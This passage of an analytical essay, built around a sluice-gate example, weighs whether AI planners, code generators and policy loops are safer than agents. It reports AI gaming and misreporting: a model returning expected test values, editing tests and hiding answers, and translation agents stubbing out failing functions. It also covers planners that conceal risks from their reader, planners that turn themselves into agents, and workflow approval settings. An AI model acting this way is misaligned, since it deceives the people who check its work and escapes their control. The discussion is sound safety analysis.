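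Karnofsky expected several objections. One was that collecting data is a kind of action, so a planner that needed a lot of data might do harm before it had advised anybody. He answered that a tool takes its data as given and can recommend collecting more. Another was that powerful AI would come from systems rewriting their own code. He replied that a tool could go through a set number of improvements and come out as a better tool. He also considered the possibility that people would build agents anyway to gain power over their rivals, and thought this called for security measures against reckless builders. Gwern Branwen later developed this worry into an argument from competition in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. Karnofsky admitted that he was not highly confident that intelligence always divides into scoring actions and then doing something with the scores.

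### Yudkowsky's reply

"Just make suggestions—don’t do anything!" is, Yudkowsky wrote, "just more English". A computer can do nothing with that sentence until somebody turns it into mathematics, and he expected the trouble to show up there. The case that he and others made over the following decade comes down to four claims:

1. Good plans for hard goals need a search over consequences.
2. The search favours whatever the objective rewards and ignores what it omits.
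3. If the plan's effect on its reader counts towards the score, the search also selects what the reader learns.
4. The reader cannot check every step.

If the claim about the plan's effect on its reader is false, a planner can still give disastrous advice, but nothing would lead it to hide the disaster.

### Whether a good plan needs a search

Yudkowsky's best example is the Rubik's Cube. Anyone can work out exactly where a given series of turns will leave the cube, but finding a short solution is hard. By his account, it took 15 years to prove that some position needs at least 20 moves, and another 15 to write a program that could solve every position in 20 or fewer. There are 18 possible turns at each step, which makes about 10²⁵ sequences of 20 moves. But Karnofsky's `foreach` line assumes that the program can try everything. A real planner has to decide which actions are worth considering,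 so its answer will depend partly on the objective and partly on which options its algorithm can easily generate.

People found 20-move solutions by studying the structure of the puzzle and writing new algorithms, not by intuition. Yudkowsky concluded that a planner able to outdo them would also have to do original computer science. Such a machine would be far more capable than a route planner.

*What’s Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, a forum post, extends the argument to higher-stakes plans. It paraphrases a conversation between its author and John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, about an oracle asked for a plan to cure cancer. Wentworth imagines a list of every possible plan, ranked by how likely it is to work. Most of the plans near the top involve acquiring resources, because resources help with nearly everything. Most of these plans would acquire resources in ways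 people would hate, because human values are complicated and only an unusual plan would respect them all. The argument so far involves no agent, so on this view the danger lies in the search for a powerful plan, whether or not the system doing the search can act.

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, replied that the same argument is clearly wrong if "cure cancer" is replaced with "win a chess game against a grandmaster". He guessed that it also fails for proving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, but he was willing to concede it for a plan to take over the galaxy. Curing cancer and founding a billion-dollar company lie somewhere in between, and the post gives no reason to group them with the dangerous tasks.

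Chess programs are evidence that a very strong search can be harmless, but not that planners can manage without search. A chess program's designers can describe everything it is able to consider, and no legal move affects anything outside the game. Another participant in the discussion suggested that safety depends mostly on how easy a task is and how isolated it is from the real world. Those criteria seem a better guide than whether the task is called a "plan". The choice between three gate positions is not isolated from the real world, but it is very easy. A plan to cure cancer would have to deal with laboratories, money, patients and regulators, and anyone who wants a better plan than human experts can produce is asking for a search through all of that.

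### Plans copied from people

Language models suggest another way to avoid this problem. Asked for a plan, a model trained only to predict text gives the sort of plan a person would probably have written. As with the factual query about what an expert would do, people have already done the searching, and the answer reflects their habits. A model that imitates a flood engineer well won't propose poisoning the farmers, because flood engineers don't usually propose such plans.

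Imitation can't produce the 20-move solution that no human would find unaided, but most people who ask for a plan want to do something like renovate a kitchen or prepare for an interview. Many competent plans for these already exist to imitate.

But developers seldom stop at imitation, and even mild selection reintroduces search, although each plan is still an imitation of something a person might write. Suppose that one in a thousand of a model's plans gets a very high score because of a flaw in the scoring. If the developers generate 100 plans and keep the top scorer, they will end up with a flawed plan about 10 per cent of the time. With 1,000 plans, this rises to about 63 per cent.

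Reinforcement learning builds this selection into the model. The model attempts a task many times, a program or a person scores the results, and training strengthens whatever led to the higher scores. The finished model may write its plan without comparing alternatives, because the comparison took place in training. Yudkowsky made a similar point about cats in a 2021 debate with Ngo. He said it is hard to find the part of a cat's brain that searches for ways to catch a mouse, but failed hunts have adjusted the whole brain, so its reflexes all help it catch mice.

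*Aren’t AIs just tools?*, part of the online supplement to a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, gives the example of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from that year. Anthropic reported that the model occasionally passed tests of its code by returning the values that the tests expected, without solving the general problem. Sometimes it changed the tests themselves. Users complained that it also hid the hard-coded answers in other files. Yudkowsky and Soares, who are campaigning against the development of more powerful AI, draw broad conclusions from this behaviour. Human programmers cheat on tests too, so a model could have learned to do it from their code. Still, the behaviour is just what one would expect if training had rewarded passing the tests, and it is unlike that of the careful programmer the users wanted.

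The same page points to METR, which measures how long a task AI models can complete. METR estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet could complete tasks that take a skilled person about one hour, and that a preview of Claude Mythos in the spring of 2026 could complete tasks that take at least 16 hours. A model probably cannot complete a job that long by recalling a plan somebody once wrote, because it has to notice what has gone wrong and revise. These figures do not directly measure how the models choose their steps, though. Reinforcement learning also starts from a model of human text and mostly reweights what that model has already learned, so many plans will still look like human ones.

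The defence from imitation was therefore good for the earliest language models but now holds only in part. It is weakest in programming and mathematics, where a machine can score millions of attempts. There is no such scorer for advice about a career or a marriage, so developers often use human approval instead, and training then also searches for what readers like to hear.

### What the objective leaves out

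The keeper at the sluice gate has been worrying about the town all week and types "Keep the town dry." The planner recommends opening the gate fully, which gives the town its lowest risk of flooding.

The request did not mention the farms. With a town flood costing 10 and a farm flood 3, the expected losses are:

| Gate position | Loss from town floods | Loss from farm floods | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
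| Shut | 4.00 | 0.06 | 4.06 |
| Half open | 1.50 | 0.30 | 1.80 |
| Fully open | 0.50 | 1.80 | 2.30 |

Half open is the best setting, but the planner that took the keeper's request literally chose a worse one. It would have done so no matter how accurate its forecasts were.

When an objective omits something, the planner can recommend a plan that does great harm to it for a tiny gain elsewhere. Moving the gate from half open to fully open cuts the town's risk by 10 percentage points and raises the farms' risk by 50. The planner would have recommended the same move if it had cut the town's risk by only a hundredth of a point, because its objective leaves out the farms' losses.

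A wider search can make this worse. Suppose the planner has the corrected objective, which includes the farms, and can also consider cutting the levee on the far bank. This would send the water into a village that nobody mentioned. The town would then flood with probability 0.01 and the farms with probability 0.05, for an expected loss of 0.25, which is lower than for any gate position. Leaving out the village did no harm when the planner had only three actions to consider, but now it leads the planner to flood the village.

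Karnofsky answers that the keeper reads the recommendation before acting on it. The keeper would surely question "Cut the levee", and the program also lists the other actions that scored well. This is a real protection, but Grace's doubt about previews applies here too, because the display may leave out the village.

The better objection is that the planner should not have read the request so literally. In his first line, Karnofsky assumes that the planner understands what the user wants as well as a human would, and no sensible person would take "keep the town dry" as permission to flood the farms. Language models are now fairly good at catching such unstated wishes. If the first line works as he assumed, townspeople and farmers are left with their ordinary disagreement over how much a farm flood matters.

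But a system can understand a wish without ranking plans by it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet cheated on its users' tests, yet Yudkowsky and Soares take the hidden answers as a sign that it had some idea of what those users really wanted. In *Dreams of Friendliness*, Yudkowsky had already asked whether an oracle would care about the consequences of its answers as its users do, and warn them if they were about to lose something valuable. An oracle that did so reliably would be a great help, but its builders would already have solved the problem they hoped to avoid by building an oracle.

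### Choosing what the reader learns

A commenter on *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* noticed an ambiguity in the line that predicts outcomes. It could predict what would happen if people carried out the action, in which case the program finds

argmax over a of E[V | do(a)]

Or it could predict what would happen if the program gave a certain output. With m for the message on the screen, it then finds

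argmax over m of E[V | do(show m)]

The two are equivalent if the reader always obeys and the message has no other effects. Otherwise they can differ greatly.

Imagine that the keeper's brother farms downstream. If the screen recommends opening the gate fully and shows that the farms will probably flood, the keeper leaves the gate shut four times in five. The planner's objective is still to keep the town dry.

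| Message | What the keeper does | Probability that the town floods |
|---|---|---|
| "Fully open", with both flood risks | Obeys one night in five, otherwise leaves the gate shut | 0.33 |
| "Half open", with both flood risks | Obeys | 0.15 |
| "Fully open", with the town's risk only | Obeys | 0.05 |

A planner that scores actions picks "fully open" and shows both risks, and its plan is usually refused. A planner that scores messages leaves out the risk to the farms because the message without it scores highest, though nothing in its code mentions deception. The planner that shows both risks does much worse on the objective they share, so developers who compared the two by counting town floods would keep the one that conceals the risk to the farms.

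In the discussion of *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, a commenter argued that this problem can arise even in chess. In the commenter's example, an oracle must give the advice most likely to result in a win against a grandmaster. It first recommends asking him how his trip to Madrid went. The grandmaster realises that his opponent knows about an affair, and tries to lose. Ngo agreed that systems that used such tactics would do better at the task, but he doubted that training would necessarily produce them, because a system can play chess extremely well without them.

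Karnofsky's defence was that his program scores actions and only then reports. Google Maps has no model of the driver's feelings, and a false report would serve no purpose. This describes route planners and the program as he wrote it well, but it gets harder to maintain as plans come to involve people. A plan to open a shop depends on how the owner, the landlord and the customers will behave, so the planner has to predict human reactions, including those of the owner who reads the plan.

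Yudkowsky thought the trouble would start even earlier, in the innocent-looking `report` line. A good explanation leaves the user with a more accurate picture of the consequences. To find one, the program has to model the user, predict what each possible explanation would lead them to believe, and choose on that basis. He borrows a commenter's example of a patient who asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The system tells the patient that death is certain and close, and the patient commits suicide in despair, which gets rid of the disease at no cost. The report may have been accurate. If the objective rewarded good results instead of accuracy, the system might tell a useful lie, and if it rewarded the user's happiness, the system would have a reason to recommend drugs.

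One remedy is to have the planner assume that the user will do whatever the screen says. In the example above, withholding the farms' risk would then gain nothing, because the planner assumes the keeper will open the gate whether or not the screen shows the risk. The real keeper sees the plan together with all the forecasts. Karnofsky's program already does something close to this.

The drawback of imagining a user who follows every step is that real people don't always do so. If someone carries out each step of a ten-step plan with probability 0.9, they will complete the whole plan only 35 per cent of the time, and a plan that is excellent when followed exactly may be awful when abandoned halfway. Users will prefer a planner that allows for their weaknesses. Imagining the user also protects only the real user, and the planner still has an incentive to propose misleading the landlord. Finally,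 developers have to keep the assumption intact during training. If they reward the system for what happened after real users read its plans, they are scoring the plans as messages to those users, even if the design specifies otherwise.

### Whether the reader can check the plan

Yudkowsky imagines asking Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat the world champion in 1997, why a certain pawn has to move. The complete answer would be a tree of billions of possible continuations. He also imagines a planner that outputs a DNA sequence with the claim that the resulting protein will cure cancer. Scientists could not confirm from the sequence that the protein would even fold into the right shape.

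But they can test the conclusion without following the reasoning. Anyone can check a solution to the Rubik's Cube by making the 20 moves. Biologists can produce the protein and try it on cells in a dish. People judge route planners by whether they reach their destination, even though they could never follow the calculations. In the 2021 debate, Yudkowsky himself said that a system which only produced machine-checkable proofs would be much easier to build safely. A proof checker can verify a proof regardless of how it was found, without anyone having to be persuaded.

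This kind of checking works when an easy trial would expose the failure. It is much less help with side effects, since a test of whether the protein kills tumour cells won't show what it does to a patient's heart ten years later. Some plans don't allow a trial at all, as when the keeper has only one attempt at managing tonight's flood.

The share of bad plans among those reviewed also matters. Wentworth thinks people imagine that about half of 100 plans from an oracle would be reasonable, when really only a tiny minority would be. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reviewer approves every acceptable plan and wrongly approves 1 per cent of the unacceptable ones. If half of all plans are acceptable, an approved plan is acceptable 99 per cent of the time. If only one in a thousand is acceptable, the same reviewer, given 100,000 plans, will approve the 100 acceptable ones and 999 unacceptable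 ones, so an approved plan is acceptable only 9 per cent of the time.

Which of these is closer to the truth depends on where the plans come from. A model that imitates competent people is likely to offer mostly acceptable plans, and the reviewer will catch nearly all of the rest. A wide search for plans no human has thought of gives much less reason for confidence. Training the system to offer only reasonable-looking plans may not help, as the post about Wentworth's argument points out, because the system might learn to make bad plans look reasonable.

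Human review does at least make serious harm harder. To cause it, a planner that cannot act has to devise a plan whose harm the people carrying it out don't notice, which takes more ability than doing the harm directly. Nobody seems to know how much more. Yudkowsky wrote in 2012 that he had thought a good deal about what people gain when a human "approves a suggestion", but had not made much progress on stating it precisely.

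### Planning without acting

In their 2021 debate, Ngo and Yudkowsky returned to Karnofsky's question from nine years earlier. Ngo asked about a system that writes plans for people to read but never carries them out. Yudkowsky asked how it would choose which plans to write. He argued that if a system designs tiny machines, it makes no obvious difference to safety whether it sends the DNA sequences directly to a laboratory or a person copies them from the screen into an email. Any plan that works is a path to some outcome, and he feared the search for such paths.

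Ngo then proposed a more specific kind of planner, which would be given a goal and a description of a situation, perhaps one that doesn't exist. Its plan would achieve the goal if somebody followed it in that situation. But the planner would not be trying to achieve anything in its own situation, which Ngo thought was an important difference from an agent.

Yudkowsky agreed that the idea was coherent and that such a system might be somewhat less dangerous, but he had two reservations. First, training a system on hypothetical problems would not guarantee that it cared only about hypothetical problems, just as natural selection for having descendants did not produce people who care only about having descendants. Second, a user could describe the real world and call it hypothetical. The resulting plan would be as dangerous as an agent's plan, and one more line of code could execute it.

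Like the planner with an imaginary, obedient user, Ngo's planner scores a plan by what would happen if somebody followed it, not by the effect of showing it to the person who asked. If training really produced such a system, it would have no incentive to manipulate its reader, but it could still recommend cutting the levee. Yudkowsky's laboratory argument is therefore strong against the claim that such planners are safe, but weaker against the claim that they are merely safer. Even the Scientist AI paper concedes that requests for plans may bring agency back.

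Ngo also suggested that the difference might be one of degree. Perhaps developers could train a system to spend 99 per cent of its effort on the problem and only 1 per cent on manipulating the people who would carry out the plan, for instance by limiting it to a short, general description of the plan. Yudkowsky replied that 1 per cent would be enough if the system spent it working out how to kill its operators. He said that he could easily write a safe program that told Ngo to go and save the world, but that a short plan that worked would be hard to find, and the danger would lie in finding it. Neither persuaded the other. Ngo was mostly thinking of systems a little more capable than people, while Yudkowsky doubted that anything so limited could do what he thought the world needed.

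Armstrong took the argument about search further in *Tools want to become agents*. A good plan makes the best use of whatever its owner controls, such as money, energy and influence. The owner also controls the planner, which may be the most capable resource of all. Armstrong argued that, for almost any goal, the best plan a very capable planner could find would turn the planner into an agent with that goal. This need not be explicit in the plan, which might have the planner's software copied into another machine as a side effect, or arrange things so that people kept coming back for advice and always took it. One critic objected that a tool told to do a finite task "and stop" would not create an agent, because the agent would not stop. Armstrong answered that the planner could suggest a plan that turns it into an agent and then stop as instructed. He admitted that he had shown this only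 for toy examples, and that working out how far it applied to real systems would be a much longer project. A planner that can choose only between three gate positions has no such plan available, but it would have one if the keeper asked for a way to run the gate without a keeper.

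## Requests for executable code

A keeper who wants to automate the gate has to ask for a program. The answer is text on a screen, as with a plan query, but a computer will follow it instead of a person. That removes most of what weakened the influence of advice on the novices in the biology trial, who had to carry it out by hand, and on the operator who followed it only nine times in ten. A computer executes the program every time, without needing to understand it.

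When a computer runs the code, no person carries out the steps, so nobody is there to refuse one. A digger under computer control will follow an instruction to cut the levee, whereas a human keeper would probably stop and call someone. A program can also act faster than anyone can intervene, and it may be too long for anyone to read. It can contain a policy that goes on choosing actions for years after the system gave its answer, and it can start another AI.

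Few programs have all of these features. The table compares four that the keeper might ask for.

| Program | Acts with no person in between | Too fast to stop | Too long to read | Contains a policy | Starts another AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A function that sorts river readings by size | Yes, but it only returns a list | Yes, but there is little to stop | No | No | No |
| A one-off script that corrects errors in the logbook | Yes | Yes | Rarely | Only a rule for odd entries | No |
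| A controller for the sluice gate | Yes, every night | No, because the river takes hours to rise | Possibly | Yes | Not usually |
| A program that trains a model to run the gate | Yes | No, because training may take days | No, but nobody can read the model | The trained model does | Yes |

The sorting function affects the river only if somebody uses its list to make a decision. The logbook script could overwrite ten years of readings in under a second, but the keeper would lose nothing if they had a copy. The controller acts slowly enough for a person to interrupt it, but the keeper asked for it so they could sleep through the night, and may not be awake to intervene.

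The training program might be only a few hundred lines long, and an engineer could understand every one of them. But the model it produces may consist of billions of numbers, and the engineer can't learn from reading the program how that model will respond to a flood unlike any in its data. A reader may therefore understand a short program completely without knowing what its effects will be.

### From robot loops to programs that start agents

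In *Code as Policies*, Liang, Huang and colleagues (2022) used Codex, an OpenAI language model trained on code, to write programs for robots. They gave it some example commands paired with programs, followed by a new command. For "move rightwards until you see the apple", Codex wrote a two-line loop that keeps the robot moving right until the camera detects an apple. The two lines include no way to stop the robot if no apple appears. Earlier systems had used language models to choose from ready-made skills, such as picking up a can. Codex wrote the feedback loop itself, so its program determined how the robot would respond to what the camera detected.

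Liang and colleagues ran programs like this on a real robot arm and on a wheeled robot in a kitchen. When a program called a function that did not exist, the system had the model write it, along with any missing functions that the new one called. Before running the result, the system checked that it imported no other software, used no special variables and did not call commands that run text as code. These checks limit what a program can reach on the computer, but they don't cover where the arm will go. In simulation, the programs succeeded on 97 per cent of multi-step tasks of a familiar kind and 62 per cent of spatial reasoning tasks with unfamiliar instructions and objects. Liang and colleagues acknowledged that they "cannot tell if a response will be correct a priori".

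Later robot systems also moved code writing inside the loop. The survey *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) describes systems that generate a program, run it, monitor the result and continue from there. Coding assistants work in much the same way. Anthropic's Claude Code, which companies were using by the summer of 2025, can write a program, run it, read the errors and revise it within a single task.

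Such assistants depend on a *scaffold*, ordinary program code that calls an AI model repeatedly and acts on its answers. Human programmers used to write the scaffold. Anthropic's *A harness for every task* (2026) announced that Claude could now write its own for each task, using a feature called dynamic workflows. Claude writes a script, and a separate program runs it in the background. According to Anthropic's *Orchestrate subagents at scale with dynamic workflows*, one run can involve dozens to hundreds of agents. Its sample script, about ten lines long, looks for missing login checks in a web application. One agent lists the files, then the script starts another agent for each file and returns all the findings together.

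Anthropic says that a workflow "moves the plan into code". Without a workflow, Claude chooses what to do next at each turn, and nobody can inspect a choice before Claude makes it. A script can be easier to oversee because the user can read its loops and branches in advance. But the script specifies only the instructions each agent receives, so reading it won't reveal what the agents will do. How often the user can read the script also depends on the settings.

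| Setting | When Claude Code asks the user to approve a workflow |
|---|---|
| Manual | Before every run, unless the user has waived this for a saved workflow |
| Auto | Before the first launch only |
| Auto, with automatic workflows switched on | Never |
| Bypass permissions | Never |
| Started by another program | Never, though other permission rules apply |

The agents' own actions still go through the usual permission checks. In auto mode, a classifier reviews those actions and does not treat the script's instructions to an agent as a request from the user. A script therefore can't authorise its agents by issuing orders in the user's name. Anthropic also now requires the user to type the keyword that requests a workflow. In earlier versions, the keyword worked even in a comment that someone else had left on the code.

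### A million lines in eleven days

Jarred Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, describes how much code one person can now request. Sumner created Bun, a popular program for running JavaScript. It was written in 535,496 lines of a language called Zig and had memory errors, such as using memory after freeing it. Rust, another language, has a compiler that rejects many such errors before the program can run. Sumner estimated that translating Bun into Rust by hand would take three engineers about a year. He directed around 50 workflows, with about 64 copies of Claude working at once at the peak, and merged the translation after 11 days. Sumner is not a neutral source, because he works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and he was using an unreleased Anthropic model.

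The translation added just over a million lines. Reading them at one line every two seconds, eight hours a day, would take 70 days, and at its fastest Claude was writing 1,300 lines a minute. Sumner read a lot of the code side by side with the original and relied on other checks for the rest. Two other copies of Claude reviewed each change without seeing the author's reasoning, and were told to assume the change was wrong. The compiler reported about 16,000 errors, which the agents fixed. The new version also had to pass Bun's existing tests, which make more than a million checks, and Sumner confirmed that the tests were running.

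The AI reviewers found real mistakes. In one case, the new code passed a piece of memory to a C library that would later free it, then freed the memory itself. This would have caused the kind of memory corruption that the move to Rust was supposed to prevent. The compiler had accepted the code because it can't check what a C library does.

The agents also replaced functions that had errors with empty ones when Sumner asked them to get the code to compile. Empty functions compile, so the request had the same flaw as "keep the town dry". Sumner noticed, partly because the agents had begun writing suspiciously long comments to justify their workarounds. He told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the problem went away within a few hours.

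Sumner knows of 19 things that the translation broke, all of which his team has since fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. For example, one line updated a list and checked that the update had worked. Zig always runs such a line, but Rust leaves it out of the version released to users. The list was therefore never updated in that version, and a feature for reloading web pages failed in some projects. The version that developers use for debugging still worked. In another case, a placeholder value that nobody had replaced cut the number of long file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to about 270,000. The tests evidently never exceeded that limit, but some real projects did.

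Nineteen is a small number for a million lines, and by Sumner's count the new version fixes 128 bugs from the last Zig version. Claude Code has run on the Rust version since June, which the programmer Simon Willison (2026) confirmed by finding the names of Rust files inside his own copy. But a translation is unusually easy to check, because the old program shows what the new one should do in every case. Bun also had an extensive set of tests already. The keeper who asks for a gate controller has no earlier program or existing tests to check the code against.

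### Review when output doubles

Most code requests are part of somebody's ordinary work, and the resulting code competes for the attention of the same few reviewers. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company whose chief technology officer decided in June 2025 to use AI to double each engineer's output within a year, which he measured by the number of code changes each engineer completed. By April 2026, developers were submitting about twice as many changes as before, and the company attributed about 90 per cent of all changes to AI.

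| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Changes submitted per active developer each month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share of changes that at least one person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Share on which a human reviewer wrote a comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Share that an AI reviewed | about 19% | about 84% |

The number of changes grew 3.1-fold, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold. If the percentages start from the same months as the totals, the number of changes that no person reviewed rose about ninefold, while the number that a person commented on rose by only about two-thirds. The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month but approved roughly twice as many without comment. The company kept up partly with more human review but mostly by having AI review the changes.

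This caused no sudden drop in quality that He and colleagues could detect. Developers did not undo a larger share of their changes, and AI-written changes were no less likely than others to be accepted. Reviewers were not simply approving them without scrutiny, because AI-written changes took about 20 per cent longer to get from a first human review to acceptance. But a high acceptance rate means little if reviewers have become more lenient, and the share of changes that developers undo leaves out service failures, undiscovered defects and code that will be hard to maintain. The company may also have used AI mostly for safer changes.

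*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found a similar pattern in open-source projects for AI research and development, which are likely to contain programs that train models. People reviewed about 80 per cent of the changes that showed no sign of AI. The rate for changes with signs of AI was typically 8 percentage points lower, but this gap vanished when the study weighted the figures by contributor. The gap may therefore depend more on who uses AI than on how reviewers treat its code. The review rate for the most heavily automated contributors, which the study calls "fleet operators", fell from about 50 per cent at the start of 2024 to below 30 per cent.

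### What a proof can establish

The strongest reply to the worry about code is that people may not need to read it if machines can check it. In some ways, this makes a program safer to request than a plan. A keeper can run a controller against a century of recorded river levels before connecting it to the motor, but nobody can run English advice through a test suite. Tests cover only the cases that somebody thought to include, while a formal proof can cover every case.

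Suppose the keeper wants the water level at the town never to pass 300 centimetres. The controller reads a gauge every five minutes. Whenever the level is above 290, it keeps the gate fully open until the next reading, and otherwise it may put the gate wherever it likes. The proof assumes that the level can't rise by more than 10 centimetres in five minutes, and that it doesn't rise at all while the gate is fully open. If w(t) is the level at one reading and w(t + 1) the level at the next, there are two cases:

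w(t) ≤ 290, so w(t + 1) ≤ 290 + 10 = 300

290 < w(t) ≤ 300, so w(t + 1) ≤ w(t) ≤ 300

In both cases, a level within the limit at one reading is still within it at the next, so a level that starts within the limit always stays there. The same assumptions rule out a higher peak between readings. The proof covers every possible sequence of river levels that fits the assumptions, which testing could not do. It holds however long the rest of the program is, and whether a person or an AI wrote it, as long as a proof checker can confirm that the program always obeys the 290-centimetre rule.

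This means the keeper has to read only the specification, which is that w never exceeds 300, and the two assumptions, instead of thousands of lines of code. Proposals for oracles limited to proving theorems rest on similar reasoning. Rust's compiler already does something similar on a smaller scale, since it accepts ordinary Rust code only if it can verify that the code will never use memory after freeing it. But about 4 per cent of Bun's new code is in blocks marked "unsafe", where programmers can do things that the compiler can't verify.

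The proof establishes that the program meets its specification if the assumptions hold, but they may not hold for the real river. On the figures used earlier, the town floods on 9 per cent of nights with heavy rain even when the gate is fully open. On those nights the level must rise with the gate open, so the second assumption is false and the proof, though valid, does not apply to this river. The gauge may also jam, or the motor may fail. *Beyond NL2Code* (2026), a survey of AI systems that write code, calls this gap between code and the physical world the central bottleneck in using code to control robots. Code is made of exact symbols, while physical movement is continuous, partly random and dependent on things like calibration.

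The specification may also fail to capture what the keeper wanted. The checker would accept a program that opens the gate fully and never touches it again, even though this would flood the farms on most nights of the season. The keeper can add a limit on the water level at the farms. But there may be nights when no program can respect both limits, so the keeper must also specify which one takes priority. That depends on how much worse a town flood is than a farm flood, which no proof can determine. Even with these additions, the program could erase the logbook every morning without violating the specification.

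How much this matters depends on the program. The complete specification for the sorting function is that its output must contain the same readings as the input, in increasing order. Proving that the function does this covers nearly everything a user could want. At the other extreme, an engineer might prove that a training program calculates each update to the model correctly, but this would reveal almost nothing about where the finished model will set the gate.

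### Effects that nobody asked about

Wentworth gives a more dramatic example of an incomplete request in *The Fusion Power Generator Scenario*. Somebody asks a future language model, "GPT-N", to design a cheap fusion generator that a person could build in a garage. The design works as requested, and its owner shares the plans online. But the generator is easy to turn into a bomb. The model's answer would have revealed this if anyone had asked, but nobody did. Once the plans are public, nobody can take them back. Wentworth concludes that a system isn't safe if its safety relies on people asking the right questions. People are least likely to know what to ask about problems too complicated for them to understand, which are also the most useful problems to give a powerful AI.

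A commenter objected that no tool is inherently safe, and that people have defended tool AI on the narrower ground that it would not work against its users. Wentworth replied with the story of an aircraft whose flap and landing-gear levers were identical and side by side. Pilots kept pulling the wrong one until somebody put a small rubber wheel on the landing-gear lever. A designer can fix a safety problem once, so that users don't have to avoid the same mistake every time they use the machine.

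The commenter answered that accident rates have been falling for centuries as people learn from their mistakes, and might keep falling towards zero. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people make 50,000 requests a year and one in 10,000 has a serious effect nobody asked about, which makes five accidents in the first year. If the rate halves every year, the expected total will never exceed ten. That limit would be reassuring if the accidents were like the errors in Bun, which Sumner's team could find and fix, but not if one of them were a design for a bomb that anyone could build.

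Other commenters doubted that a language model would produce the design, since it imitates human writing and no human has built such a generator. One of them pointed out that imitation could make things worse. If 99 per cent of the people capable of inventing the generator noticed the danger and kept quiet, only the remaining 1 per cent would publish. A model asked to continue an article that begins "To make a fusion reactor" would then be imitating the people who had missed the danger.

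Adding the missing effects to the request one at a time does not look promising. In *what are the known difficulties with this alignment approach*, a forum discussion, someone had specified a limit on radiation from a fusion plant. A commenter asked whether they had also remembered toxic chemicals, waste heat and electromagnetic interference, then raised self-replicating machines. The reply was to give the AI smaller tasks, such as building one auxiliary power system from a fixed set of parts, and have people check each one. These checks should help with faults inside a part, but they wouldn't necessarily reveal that the finished generator could serve as a bomb, because that depends on the whole design.

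A different proposal in the discussion of Wentworth's scenario would give the system some responsibility for what the user has overlooked. Before handing over a design, the system would have to be confident that the user wanted it and understood what it would lead to. Under this rule, the system would first discuss the farms with the keeper who asked for a controller to protect the town. It would still have to decide which consequences were worth raising, and Grace's doubt about previews applies to that choice.

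## Policy queries and the repeated question "what next?"

A keeper who doesn't trust a program with the gate could ask for a list of settings instead. A plan for a ten-hour night has ten entries, one for each hour, and the keeper can follow it without looking at the river. A policy also covers what to do if the river does something unexpected. Suppose the gauge can show five levels, and the keeper reads it each hour before setting the gate. The policy needs an entry for each of the 5 possible first readings, for each of the 5² possible pairs of readings by the second hour, and so on up to the 5¹⁰ possible sequences of ten:

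5 + 5² + … + 5¹⁰ = 12,207,030

Reading the whole table aloud at one entry per second would take 141 days, but the keeper would use only ten of the entries on any one night.

Many good policies are far shorter. If only the latest reading matters, five entries are enough, and if the hour matters too, fifty are enough. But a river at the third level that is still rising may call for a different setting from one that is falling, and it is hard to know in advance how much of the history will matter. So policies are seldom written out as tables. Usually the keeper gets code that works out each entry when needed, or gets one entry at a time by reporting the latest reading every hour and asking "what next?"

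### A loop in place of a table

The keeper can also hand the asking over to a scaffold of five lines:

```
history = []
for hour in range(10):
    history.append(read_gauge())
    setting = ask_system(history, "What next?")
    move_gate(setting)
```

Write π(h) for the setting that the system gives when the readings so far are h. In the first hour, the loop moves the gate to π(h) for the first reading, exactly as a keeper with the full table would. The river then responds in the same way, so each possible second reading is as likely as it would have been with the table. The same reasoning applies to every later hour, which gives

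P(outcome | do(run the loop)) = P(outcome | do(follow π))

This holds if the system sees the whole history, replies in time, and always gives the same reply to the same history, or at least gives each reply with the same probability. Nobody has to write down the 12 million entries or even ask for a policy. Karnofsky's planner, which only displays its top-ranked action, would fit into the fourth line unchanged.

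π is not necessarily a good policy. Answers to "what next?" are better when they allow for the questions still to come. A natural alternative is to work out the best fixed plan for the remaining hours and report its first step, but that step can be too cautious or too drastic. A fixed plan has to cover every possibility in advance, without using the new reading the keeper will have in an hour.

The loop adds feedback, persistence and memory. Feedback comes from the gauge readings, without which the system can only output a fixed plan. Persistence comes from the `for` line, without which the system gives one piece of advice and stops. Memory comes from the history. If the program clears it every hour, the system follows a rule based on the latest reading alone.

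The loop does not train the model. If the town floods at midnight, the model can take the flood into account at one o'clock because the flood is in the history, but the model itself has not changed. The flood would change how it answers next week only if its developers trained it on the logs. The loop also does not give the model goals of its own. A model that answers each question by imitating a flood engineer is still imitating one on the tenth question.

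Still, a goal can persist in the arrangement without persisting in the model. If the program repeats "keep flood damage low" every hour for ten hours, the arrangement steers the river towards that goal the whole time, even if the model would have done nothing more after its first reply. The loop also raises the model's influence, because the program now acts on every answer. The amount of outcome selection depends on how the model picks its answers. If the loop asked only how much rain to expect and opened the gate above some threshold, whoever chose the threshold would have written the policy.

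### What the controller gains by looking

Engineers distinguish *open-loop* control, which follows a plan fixed in advance, from *closed-loop* control, which adjusts each action to what has been observed. The earlier figures for the sluice can illustrate the difference. With a town flood counted as 10 and a farm flood as 3, the best fixed setting was half open, with an expected harm of 1.80. In the closed-loop version, the keeper sees how hard it is raining before choosing a setting, and we assume that the farms' risk depends only on the gate.

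| Rain | Expected harm, gate shut | Expected harm, gate fully open |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy (half of nights) | 7.56 | 2.70 |
| Light (half of nights) | 0.56 | 1.90 |

Opening the gate fully in heavy rain and shutting it in light rain gives an average of 1.63. This is better than always leaving it half open, even though half open is the best of the three fixed settings.

There is a limit to what looking can add. Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* (2000), proved that

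ΔH_closed ≤ ΔH_open + I(X; C)

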